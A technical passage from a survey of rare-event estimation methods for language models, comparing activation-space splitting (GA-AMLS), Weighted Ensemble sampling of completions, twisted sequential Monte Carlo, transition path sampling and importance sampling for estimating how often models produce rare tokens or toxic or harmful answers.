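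Training is a bigger obstacle, because it gives the weights structure that the error analysis doesn't cover. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the procedure worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees no longer hold once the network is partly trained. A possible extension would treat trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but identifying the structured part may require a record of how the network was trained.

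## Splitting in the activation space of small transformers

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses activations inside a language model as its particles instead of texts, because activations can change by small amounts and tokens cannot. They tested it on the benchmark of rare next tokens.

Splitting in activation space removes the need to search for a triggering text, but its Markov chain moves need a formula for the distribution they preserve, and nobody has one for the activations that random inputs produce. GA-AMLS therefore replaces the true distribution with an activation prior, a simpler distribution over activations. Even if the moves work perfectly, the accuracy of its estimates is limited by how closely this prior matches the true distribution.

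### The algorithm

For one model, one input distribution and one target token, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs. For each one, record the activation a, a vector of 512 numbers, just before the model's final normalization.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. Choose a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and whiten each activation by setting u = A⁻¹(a − μ).
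3. As the prior π, use 512 independent Student-t distributions, one for each whitened coordinate, with 5 degrees of freedom, center 0 and scale 1. A Student-t distribution looks like a normal distribution but has heavier tails.
4. Start 2,000 particles at recorded activations, chosen at random.
5. Undo the whitening for each particle and finish the model's calculation. The score is the target token's logit minus the largest other logit, and the rare event is a score of at least 0.
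6. Set the next level at the score that the best 40% of particles reach, or at 0 if that is lower. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles that reach the level.
7. Discard the other particles, copy random survivors until there are 2,000 again, and apply 900 Langevin moves to each.
8. Repeat from step 5 until the level reaches 0.

The algorithm performs the first two steps once for each model and input distribution, and can reuse the results for every target token. After that, it computes each score with only the final normalization and one multiplication by the matrix that produces the logits, without running the whole model.

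The final normalization subtracts the average of the 512 numbers from each and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting activations all lie on one curved surface, which particles would have to stay on. Parulekar and Liu use the activations before this step so that particles can move freely.

Whitening helps the particles move because a few raw coordinates vary far more than the rest. A random move with the same size in every coordinate has to be small enough for the narrowest one. If the widest coordinate has 100 times the spread of the narrowest, crossing it with random steps that small takes on the order of 100², or 10,000, moves. In all three models, the variances of the raw coordinates differed by orders of magnitude. Whitening made them much more even, including on inputs not used to compute the whitening.

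In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates, out of several thousand, that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In most of these models, the outlier coordinates make common tokens such as "the" more likely. Setting the 36 outliers in Pythia-12b to zero increased the number of different tokens it predicted over 50,000 texts from 7,504 to 11,116. If small transformers behave similarly, their outliers make rare tokens less likely, and a rare token's probability may depend on the tails of just these coordinates.

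### Langevin moves above a level

A Langevin move combines a random step with a push toward higher density:

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ.

Here ξ is a vector of independent standard normal variables and h sets the step size. For a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the push on a coordinate with value u is −6hu/(5 + u²). If h = 0.1, a coordinate at 3 moves to 2.87 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45. For a coordinate at 10, the push toward zero is only 0.06, compared with 1 under a standard normal prior. The heavier tails therefore let a few coordinates stay at extreme values.

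The proposal has to pass two tests. If the score of u′ is below the current level, the particle stays at u. Otherwise, the algorithm accepts u′ with probability

min(1, π(u′)q(u|u′) / (π(u)q(u′|u))),

where q(u′|u) is the density of proposing u′ from u, a normal density with mean u + h∇log π(u) and variance 2h in each coordinate. The ratio of the q terms is needed because a move toward the center is easier to propose than the reverse move. During the first 126 moves at each level, the algorithm adjusts h so that it accepts about 57% of proposals. It then keeps h fixed, since continued adjustment could disturb the distribution that the moves preserve.

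The method uses the gradient of the prior, which contains no information about the target token. This gradient pulls particles back toward typical activations, usually away from the rare event. Only the rising levels move the population toward the event. The gradient-based methods for image classifiers instead used the gradient of the network's score, and *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) likewise uses the model's gradient to reach the event faster. The prior's gradient is easier to compute because it has a simple formula and needs no backpropagation.

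Wang, Broccardo and Song (2017) had already tried this approach in structural engineering, in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis*. Their method moves each particle under a force derived from the input density and treats the level as a wall that the particle cannot cross. For standard normal inputs, a particle that starts at u with a random normal velocity v is at exactly u cos t + v sin t after time t. This is the Gaussian-preserving proposal from subset simulation, with ρ = cos t.

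*Efficiently Handling Constraints with Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithms* (Chang, Tang and Zhu, 2023) proves that Langevin moves with this two-part test preserve the right distribution whatever the shape of the allowed region. It also proves that the number of moves needed grows only about as fast as the number of dimensions, but this requires a convex region and a density whose logarithm is strongly concave. The Student-t density fails the second condition wherever a coordinate is more than √5 (about 2.24) from zero, and in a typical draw from the prior, about 39 of the 512 coordinates are that far out. The proof therefore does not guarantee that 900 moves are enough.

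The moves did well in tuning, which used tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ that direct sampling can measure with little computation. The best random-walk versions typically had about twice the loss of the best Langevin versions, even with 1,500 moves instead of 750. Parulekar and Liu also tried adapting the shape of each step to the particle's position, using the method in Srinivasan, Wibisono and Wilson (2024), *High-accuracy sampling from constrained spaces with the Metropolis-adjusted Preconditioned Langevin Algorithm*. It didn't improve the results enough to justify the extra computation.

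### Two distributions in one product

Parulekar and Liu describe the result as an estimate of the target's probability under the prior, but their pseudocode does something slightly different. The particles start at real activations, so the first factor, 0.4, is the probability of passing the first level L₁ under the true distribution. The moves then carry the survivors toward the prior, and all later factors describe the prior. With ideal moves and many particles, the product approaches

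P_real(s ≥ L₁) × P_prior(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₁) = P_prior(s ≥ 0) × P_real(s ≥ L₁)/P_prior(s ≥ L₁),

where s is the score. This equals the probability under the prior only if both distributions give the first level the same probability. It equals the true probability only if they agree on the chance of reaching 0 from the first level. If the prior gave the first level a probability of 0.2, for example, the estimate would be twice the probability under the prior.

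The effect of this mismatch is probably small compared with the errors described below. Since P_prior(s ≥ L₁) can't exceed 1, the mismatch can't reduce the estimate below 0.4 times the probability under the prior, so it can't explain an estimate that is 1,000 times too low.

Starting the particles from the prior would remove the inconsistency, but using the recorded activations first and switching to the prior later might be better. About 66 of the 65,536 recorded activations lie in the top 0.1% of scores, which is enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻³ to within about 12%. For an event of probability 10⁻⁹, the prior would then be needed only for the last six factors of ten, instead of nearly all nine. However, the particles would have to start from just those 66 activations, and the moves would have to spread them out.

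### The cost of one estimate

With 40% of the particles passing each level, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ needs log(10⁻⁹)/log(0.4) = 22.6 levels, or 23 in practice. Each level uses 2,000 × 900 = 1.8 million moves, with one score evaluation per move, so the run needs about 41 million evaluations. With ideal moves, the relative standard deviation would be about 13%. Sampling directly from the prior would take about 60 billion evaluations to reach the same precision.

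GA-AMLS took 408 seconds to produce an estimate for the two-layer model. This was about 300 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines pieces of recorded activations, and three to six times as long as the two methods that search for triggering inputs. Across the models, GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and used 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations.

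GA-AMLS takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per target token, so 256 targets take about 7 × 10¹⁷. Running the two-layer model on all 2³² inputs used for the reference values would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations and would give estimates for every token at once. On this benchmark, GA-AMLS therefore saves only about half the computation of the brute-force method it is meant to replace. The savings should be larger for deeper models, because the computation per score depends on the width of the activation and the size of the vocabulary, while a full run also passes through every layer.

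### Results and the choice of loss

This table gives the average shifted-power loss over the eight input distributions for the roughly symmetric version (α = 1.5) and the version that penalizes underestimates more (α = 2).

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
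| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower loss for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. QLD had the lower loss for the other four, which were hexadecimal characters and English words on the two larger models. The average losses at two layers are nearly equal only because of the hexadecimal inputs, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD 66. Without those inputs, the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

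Even the best of these averages, a loss of 17.3, reflects large errors. We would get the same loss if every estimate were too high or too low by a factor of about 110. In fact, some estimates are close to the reference value and others are extremely far from it.

With α = 2, QLD had the lower loss in all 24 combinations. A thousandfold underestimate has a loss of about 992, while a thousandfold overestimate has a loss of 5.9. QLD tends to overestimate, so most of its errors add little to its loss, while a few very low estimates account for most of the average loss for GA-AMLS. On hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, that average was 152,000, so at least one estimate was more than 150,000 times too low. QLD would be the better choice for an audit in which an underestimate could hide a serious failure, and it is also much faster.

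Because the reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens, Parulekar and Liu also group the targets by the number of times each one appeared among the 2³² reference inputs. These are the losses with α = 1.5, with GA-AMLS first and QLD second in each pair:

| Appearances | Approximate probability | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 18 / 139 | 18 / 108 | 19 / 95 |
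| 20 to 49 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 19 / 96 | 17 / 76 | 16 / 72 |
| 50 to 199 | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 / 73 | 21 / 51 | 12 / 45 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 21 / 34 | 28 / 36 | 20 / 33 |
| 2,000 or more | above 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 13 / 14 | 89 / 15 | 31 / 10 |

GA-AMLS has its largest advantage on the rarest tokens, where the reference values are least reliable. If we keep only targets with at least 50 appearances, the average losses for the two-layer model become 51 for GA-AMLS and 31 for QLD. GA-AMLS still has the lower loss on the other two models, but the gap is small on the four-layer model (23 versus 27).

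However, noise in the reference values is too small to explain GA-AMLS's advantage. Even for a token that appears only five times, the reference value is typically off by less than a factor of two, while QLD's losses on the rarest tokens correspond to errors of a thousandfold or more. GA-AMLS also does better on all three models for tokens with 50 to 199 appearances, whose reference values have a relative standard deviation of at most 14%.

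The loss function is a greater concern, because the small floor that keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero also caps it for any underestimate. For a token of probability 10⁻⁹, the cap is about 30, while a thousandfold overestimate has a loss of 59. The supposedly symmetric loss therefore favors underestimates for rare tokens. On tokens with 5 to 19 appearances, a method that always returned zero would have an average loss of about 50, which is better than QLD on all three models. The table therefore exaggerates GA-AMLS's advantage on rare tokens, but the advantage seems real, since GA-AMLS does much better than always returning zero and also beats QLD on squared error in log probability, which has no such cap.

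### Healthy chains and wrong estimates

The evidence here suggests that the very low estimates from splitting have a cause other than the usual one, which is that the particles hardly move. Acceptance rates stayed close to the intended 57%, including in runs whose final estimates were more than 1,000 times too low. In representative runs, the score's autocorrelation time was about 9 to 13 moves, which is roughly how many a particle needs to produce a new, nearly independent score. Each particle makes 900 moves.

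Repeated runs of GA-AMLS also gave similar estimates. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, including 24 chosen because their original estimates were among the furthest below the reference values. In each setting, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.3. The standard deviation of the error between tokens was much larger, at 0.7 to 3.1, a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. Differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the total variance of the logarithmic error.

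The estimates from repeated runs could therefore agree to within 30% and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000, because all five runs share the same prior. Using more particles can eventually find a missed failure region, but if the prior is wrong, it only makes the estimate under that prior more precise.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the mismatch between the prior and the real activations is a more plausible cause than slow mixing. The diagnostics alone can't establish this, because a chain can mix well within one region and never visit another. Drawing directly from the prior would be a clearer test, and it is easy to do because the prior consists of independent Student-t numbers. Suppose a token has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵ and GA-AMLS gives 10⁻⁸. Testing 41 million direct draws would take about as many scores as one GA-AMLS run for an event of probability 10⁻⁹. We would expect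 about 410 hits if the token's probability under the prior were 10⁻⁵, and 0.4 if it were 10⁻⁸. Many hits would show that the particles had failed to explore the prior, and no hits would show that the error came from the prior itself.

### How much depends on the tails

Parulekar and Liu instead changed the prior and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. They used the two-layer model and 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions, with one run per token. The results for hexadecimal inputs changed dramatically:

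| Degrees of freedom | Variance of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 8% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Infinite (normal) | 1 | 92% |

The prior made much less difference for English words and Python code ending in a colon. Slow mixing alone seems unlikely to explain such a pattern for the hexadecimal inputs, so this is good evidence that the prior matters. But with 12 tokens, 8% is a single token. The test also counts only severe underestimates. A wider prior makes unusual activations more common and so raises most estimates, which would reduce this count even if it made other estimates far too high.

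Another difficulty is that the experiment changed the width of the prior as well as the weight of its tails, as the variance column shows. A Student-t distribution with scale 1 and ν degrees of freedom has variance ν/(ν − 2), while whitened activations have variance 1. With 5 degrees of freedom, the average squared length of a particle is 853, compared with 512 for the recorded activations. With so many coordinates, a typical draw from the prior lies well outside the shell where most real activations would lie if they were roughly normal.

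To see how much the width can matter, consider the chance that a whitened activation lies more than 6 units from the center in some direction. The direction could be a single coordinate or an even mixture of all 512:

| Prior | Single coordinate | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal, variance 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Independent normal, variance 1.67 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
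| Joint Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the even mixture, the independent Student-t prior behaves almost like a wider normal distribution. A sum of many independent numbers is approximately normal, so the heavy tails of the separate coordinates nearly disappear. Most of the increase over the standard normal prior then comes from the larger variance. The effect on actual scores is harder to predict, because they depend on many directions at once and the final normalization removes part of any increase in length. A comparison with a normal prior of variance 1.67 would separate the effect of the variance from that of the tails.

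The joint Student-t prior in the last row draws a normal vector and multiplies all its coordinates by the same random factor, so extreme values tend to occur in many coordinates together. When Parulekar and Liu tested this prior with 5 degrees of freedom, the share of severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs fell from 8% to 0%. A decrease makes sense, since real activations may well become extreme in several coordinates at once. But the evidence again comes from only one token, and the joint prior also makes extreme activations much more common in most directions.

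Another advantage of the joint prior is that it doesn't depend on which A we choose to satisfy AAᵀ = Σ. Rotating the whitened coordinates gives a different A that still satisfies this condition, and it leaves the joint prior unchanged. The independent Student-t prior changes under rotation because its tails are heaviest along the coordinate axes, so two correct implementations that compute A differently could give different estimates for the same token.

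QLD assumes independence only between two pieces of real activations, while the default GA-AMLS prior treats all 512 coordinates as independent and replaces their actual distributions with a standard shape. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method doesn't remove the assumption, but argue that it makes the approximation explicit, so others can test and replace the prior.

A generative model trained on activations is one possible replacement. Luo, Feng and colleagues (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations. Such a model could capture dependence that a simple formula misses, and it supplies the approximate gradient of the log density that Langevin moves need. But the acceptance test also needs a ratio of densities, which diffusion models do not readily provide. Training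 may also require too much data. If we ran the target model on a billion inputs from the distribution of interest, direct sampling could already measure a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within 10%. A learned prior would save more computation if researchers could train it once on general text and adapt it to new input distributions with little data.

### Activations that no text produces

Splitting on an image classifier finds images that the classifier gets wrong. GA-AMLS finds activations that would make the model output the target token, but there may be no text that produces those activations.

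Almost none of the activations that splitting reaches can match a text exactly. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so those inputs can produce only a finite number of activations at a given layer and position. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls the rest of the space "holes". A continuous distribution such as the Student-t prior gives any finite set of points zero probability, so once a particle has moved, it almost surely lies in a hole. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different inputs almost surely produce different activations, so an activation that does match a text matches only one.

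The prior can still give a good estimate without an exact match if it gives each region of activation space about the same probability as real inputs do. Similarly, a smooth curve can describe people's heights well even though they are recorded in whole millimeters. The argument by Mishra and colleagues doesn't show whether the prior meets this condition, and they leave how close such points come to real activations for later work. The serious problem would be a large region that triggers the target token and has substantial probability under the prior but contains no real activations, because GA-AMLS would count the whole region.

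A token that no input can produce could therefore still receive a positive estimate. The benchmark is unlikely to reveal this error, because Wu and Hilton chose only target tokens that had appeared among the reference inputs. A useful test would be to run GA-AMLS on tokens that never appeared in 2³² inputs. Estimates well above 10⁻⁹ for many of those tokens would show that the prior puts too much weight on unreachable activations.

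Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs. Their experiments cover only models with up to four layers and activations of 512 numbers. A Student-t prior tuned on the benchmark's independently chosen tokens may not suit ordinary language or a much larger model.

The method also depends on the event being a single token. One activation then determines whether the event happens, and the logit margin gives a score that rises smoothly as the activation gets closer to producing that token. In a longer answer, each new token changes the activations that follow, and if the model samples its tokens, the same prompt can lead to both harmless and harmful answers. The distribution of activations at one position therefore isn't enough to estimate the probability of a harmful answer.

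## Rare completions: splitting while a language model writes

A language model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt in many ways, and a harmful answer may appear only once in 100,000 attempts. To estimate that probability, we fix the prompt, so all the randomness comes from token sampling. The problem then resembles the random walk, because a text also develops one step at a time. A program can copy a promising partial answer and let the model continue each copy with fresh random choices. Because the original model writes every continuation, each one comes from the right distribution, and splitting needs neither Markov chain moves nor a fitted distribution over activations.

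Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting while a language model writes, using a method from physics called Weighted Ensemble. They trace it to Huber and Kim, who introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins meet and bind. It is now a common tool for simulating molecules and the chemistry of cells.

### The algorithm

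Each particle is a partial text with a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. The user chooses the number of texts N and a series of checkpoints, for example every few tokens:

1. Start N empty texts after the prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every text to the next checkpoint. Each text keeps its weight.
3. Group the texts into bins, so that texts in the same bin seem about equally likely to end in the rare event.
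4. Decide how many texts each occupied bin will hold next. Liu and colleagues give each one about the same number and keep the total at N.
5. Refill each bin by drawing at random from its own texts, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. If a bin has total weight W and receives n texts, give each of them the weight W/n.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the texts are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the texts in which the event occurred.

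Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts look promising at the first checkpoint. The two bins have weights of 0.01 and 0.99, and step 5 puts 500 texts in each. The ten promising texts now have about 50 copies each, and every copy has a weight of 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The other bin shrinks from 990 texts to 500, and the weight of each text rises from 0.001 to 0.00198. If no texts are copied again and three of the 500 promising copies end in the event, those three add 6 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. Direct sampling with 1,000 texts can't give an estimate between 0 and 0.001.

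Unlike ordinary splitting, Weighted Ensemble keeps some texts in every occupied bin, so a text that looks harmless can still contribute to the estimate if it turns harmful later. Such a text has a large weight, which can make that run's estimate far too high.

### Why the bins cannot bias the estimate

Let h(x) be the probability that the model, continuing from the partial text x, will produce the event. This is the ideal score from the random walk, and nobody can compute it for a language model, but the proof only needs it to exist. Liu and colleagues follow the weighted sum

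S = w₁h(x₁) + w₂h(x₂) + … + w_N h(x_N).

At the start every text is empty, so every h equals p and S = p.

Extending the texts doesn't change S on average, because the weights stay the same and each text's h stays the same on average. Suppose a text has a 10% chance of continuing in a way that leads to the event with probability 0.2, and otherwise becomes safe. Then h is 0.02 before the extension and either 0.2 or 0 afterwards, with an average of 0.02.

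Refilling a bin doesn't change S on average either. Each new text has weight W/n and is a copy of text i with probability wᵢ/W. The n new texts therefore contribute on average

n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) h(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢh(xᵢ),

where the sums run over the old texts in the bin. This is what the bin contributed before. W and n cancel, so neither the choice of bins nor the number of copies affects the average.

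Once the texts are complete, h is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so S is the estimate, and its average is p. This result holds for any number of texts. The bins can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the model's activations, but not on tokens the model has not yet written. Liu and colleagues credit the general result to Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, who proved it in 2010 for a broad class of random processes, including those with memory.

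### What the bins do change

The variance of the estimate is a sum over the checkpoints, with a contribution from each of the two random steps:

- When the model extends the texts, text i contributes wᵢ²Uᵢ, where Uᵢ is the variance of h after the next stretch of writing.
- When the algorithm refills the bins, each bin contributes W²V/n, where V is the weighted variance of h among its texts.

If all the texts in a bin have the same h, then V is zero and refilling the bin adds no error. The bins therefore don't need to predict h accurately, as long as they separate texts with different values of h.

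No choice of bins can reduce the error from the first stretch of text, because copying starts only after it. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses or complies. With 1,000 texts, 99.9% of runs reach the first checkpoint with no harmful answer to copy, and the estimate is zero. Moving the checkpoint earlier doesn't help if a single token determines the outcome. Splitting works best when the event builds up through several moderately unlikely steps.

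Liu and colleagues also prove that the variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, but the bound is too loose to be useful for rare events. With 14,336 texts, 20 checkpoints and 10 equally filled bins, it allows a standard deviation of about 0.08, nearly 7,000 times the probability in their main test. A sharper result gives the exact variance for large N, but it assumes that the bins are fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues form many of the bins from the texts themselves, so they treat the formula as an approximation. Forming bins this way doesn't affect the proof that the estimate is unbiased.

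### Hidden activations as a guide

If partial texts are binned by the event's own score, texts with very different chances of producing the event end up in the same bin early on. For example, if the event is a toxic story, a toxicity classifier can score each partial text, but it measures how toxic the text already is, and almost every story looks harmless after a few words.

Liu and colleagues instead start with the model's activations, which other researchers had found can indicate early on whether an answer will be safe. At each early checkpoint, the algorithm represents every text by an activation vector, such as the average over the tokens written so far, and groups the vectors by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centers among the vectors and assigns each vector to its nearest center. At a preset later checkpoint, the algorithm switches to bins based on the classifier's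 score. Neither stage requires training.

The particles here are texts, rather than activations as in the previous section. The activations serve only to choose which texts to copy. If they are uninformative, the estimate is less precise but still describes the original model.

### The toxic-story test

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. Liu and colleagues gave it the opening of a story and estimated the probability that a toxicity classifier would score the completed text above a threshold. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of the other methods used at most 14,336 texts.

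They also tested two methods that change how the model writes. One is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applied to language models. The other is importance sampling from an altered version of the model, which comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

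In the table below, the gain is the variance of direct sampling with 14,336 texts divided by the variance of the method. The direct-sampling row is a calculation from the reference probability. The gains for the last two methods apply the same formula to their published spreads:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that return zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
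| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, event score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, last token's activation, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, average activation, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
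| Importance sampling from an altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.63 |

The differences between the averages mean little. The reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories, so its relative standard deviation is 28%. Even for the best bins, the average over all runs has a standard error of more than 25%. The spread and the share of zeros are more informative, although both are rough. The shares of zeros for Weighted Ensemble match 34 runs, not the 40 that Liu and colleagues state, so 2.9% would be a single run.

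Direct sampling with 14,336 texts misses the event with probability (1 − 1.24 × 10⁻⁵)¹⁴³³⁶, or about 84%. The best bins nearly eliminated estimates of zero but only about halved the variance. The relative standard deviation was still about 160%, compared with 237% for direct sampling. Reducing it to 10% would take about 3.7 million texts with the best bins and about 8 million with direct sampling.

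A method can nearly eliminate estimates of zero without becoming more accurate. Suppose there is one round of copying, 1% of the texts go into a promising bin, and only half of the toxic stories come from that bin. After copying, each bin has 7,168 texts. The promising bin produces about four toxic stories per run, each with a weight of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and only 1% of runs return zero. But about 96% of runs contain no toxic story from the ordinary bin, and their estimates average half the true value. In the other 4%, a text from the ordinary bin turns toxic and adds 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, which is 11 times the true probability. The variance is the same as for direct sampling. If the promising bin accounted for 92% of the toxic stories, the variance would be lower than for direct sampling by a factor of about 5.6.

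When the bins were based only on the score, about 97% of the final texts were toxic, the highest share of any method, but the variance was more than twice that of direct sampling. This is probably because most of these texts descended from a few ancestors, as in the random walk with too many copies per level. A method can therefore produce many toxic stories and still estimate their frequency poorly.

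The estimate also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless story in 100,000, false alarms would account for about 80% of an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Copying texts with high scores would then mostly produce stories that it wrongly flags. Someone should therefore read a sample of the texts behind an estimate this small.

### Larger models and more common events

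Liu and colleagues also estimated how often two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, give harmful answers to requests they should refuse. These events were much more common. In the three harm categories they report in most detail, the reference probabilities were 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%. They ran each method five times, with 1,024 answers per run.

The average estimates from Weighted Ensemble with activations were within 14% to 26% of the reference values. Importance sampling from an altered model was off by 31% to 129%, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero in every run for the rarest category. Weighted Ensemble also took less time than either, because it required no learning step before sampling.

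However, direct sampling with 1,024 answers would have relative standard deviations of about 19% and 16% for the two more common categories, compared with about 20% in the published Weighted Ensemble results. Weighted Ensemble does better only for the rarest category, where it reduces the spread from about 62% to 27%, and five runs give only a rough estimate of that spread. These results show that the method works on larger models, but they don't test it on events that need splitting.

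### Changing the definition of the event

An advantage of Weighted Ensemble is that a new classifier can score the same texts if the definition of harm changes after a run. The weighted texts represent the model's whole output distribution, so adding up the weights of the texts in which an event occurs gives an unbiased estimate of its probability.

Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 for another story opening, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the average-activation bins, the reused texts gave an estimate within about 1% of the new value. Both methods that favor the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

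The ideal proposal for the original event would produce only texts that meet the original definition, so it would never produce texts that meet only the new definition. A real proposal usually gives every text some chance, in which case reusing it for the new event still gives an unbiased estimate. But a typical run can miss the newly included texts, as with any proposal that rarely samples part of the event.

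Reusing Weighted Ensemble runs also has limits. Lowering the threshold on the same score keeps the new event close to the old one. But the bins would not particularly help testers estimate how often the toxic-story runs revealed private information, and the estimate could be less precise than one from direct sampling.

### Learning which texts are promising

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies promising partial texts, but it relies on learned predictions. A twist function ψ assigns each partial text a number that estimates its future value. For a rare event, the perfect twist is h. The twists define a series of intermediate distributions,

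π_t(x) ∝ p(x) × ψ_t(x),

where p(x) is the model's probability of writing the partial text x of length t. If the original model writes the next token and the twist rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the text's weight increases tenfold. From time to time, the algorithm copies texts in proportion to their weights and makes the weights equal again.

With a perfect twist, each intermediate distribution contains exactly the partial texts that lead to the event, in the right proportions. Earlier applications to language models used information about the current token or the next few. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues wanted the intermediate distributions to reflect the complete text, because a property such as toxicity may become clear only at the end.

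A twist has to supply useful numbers, while bins only have to group similar texts. Yang and colleagues point out that training twists requires examples of the event, which are hard to find when the event is rare.

Intermediate levels could help, since texts that reach an easier event can provide examples for learning about a harder one. In August 2026, four of the five Weighted Ensemble researchers combined levels with twists in *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*. Their later paper leaves this version out of its main comparisons, so the weak results for twisted sequential Monte Carlo above don't show how well the multilevel version works.

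### Rewriting the end of a text

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from complete texts and use a Markov chain to change them. Their method, transition path sampling, comes from the study of molecules. It samples from a tilted distribution like those for images and next tokens, here proportional to p(x) × e^(−λφ(x)), where φ is the score and a negative λ favors high scores. Each move has three parts:

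1. Cut the current text at a random position.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new text with probability min(1, e^(−λ(φ(new) − φ(old)))), and otherwise keep the old one.

This acceptance rule applies when the original model generates the ending and all texts have the same length, because the probabilities of the two endings then cancel and acceptance depends only on the scores. Dorman and colleagues run chains with several values of λ and combine them using MBAR, which jointly estimates the unknown normalizing constants of the tilted distributions and reweights all the texts to the original model.

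They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a smaller model in the same family. One score was a standard measure of reading difficulty, and the other was the text's probability under the model. Both can be computed for every complete text, so they can guide the chain.

The chain has the same difficulty mixing as the Markov chains in subset simulation. Cutting a text near its end changes little, and the algorithm usually rejects new versions made by cutting near the beginning because they lose most of what made the text unusual. If the rare texts form separate groups that share only their first few words, the chain may never move between them. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known reference probabilities, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Copying partial texts avoids this problem, although it too can miss a group of rare texts if their beginnings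 look ordinary.

### Sampling from an altered model

The remaining approach is importance sampling, with an altered version of the model as the proposal. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations as it generates text.

They first showed why one answer per request is not enough to judge a model's safety. On 313 harmful requests, one eight-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only 1.6% when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. With one answer per request, it looked safer than another model of similar size, but after about 1,000 samples per request it looked less safe.

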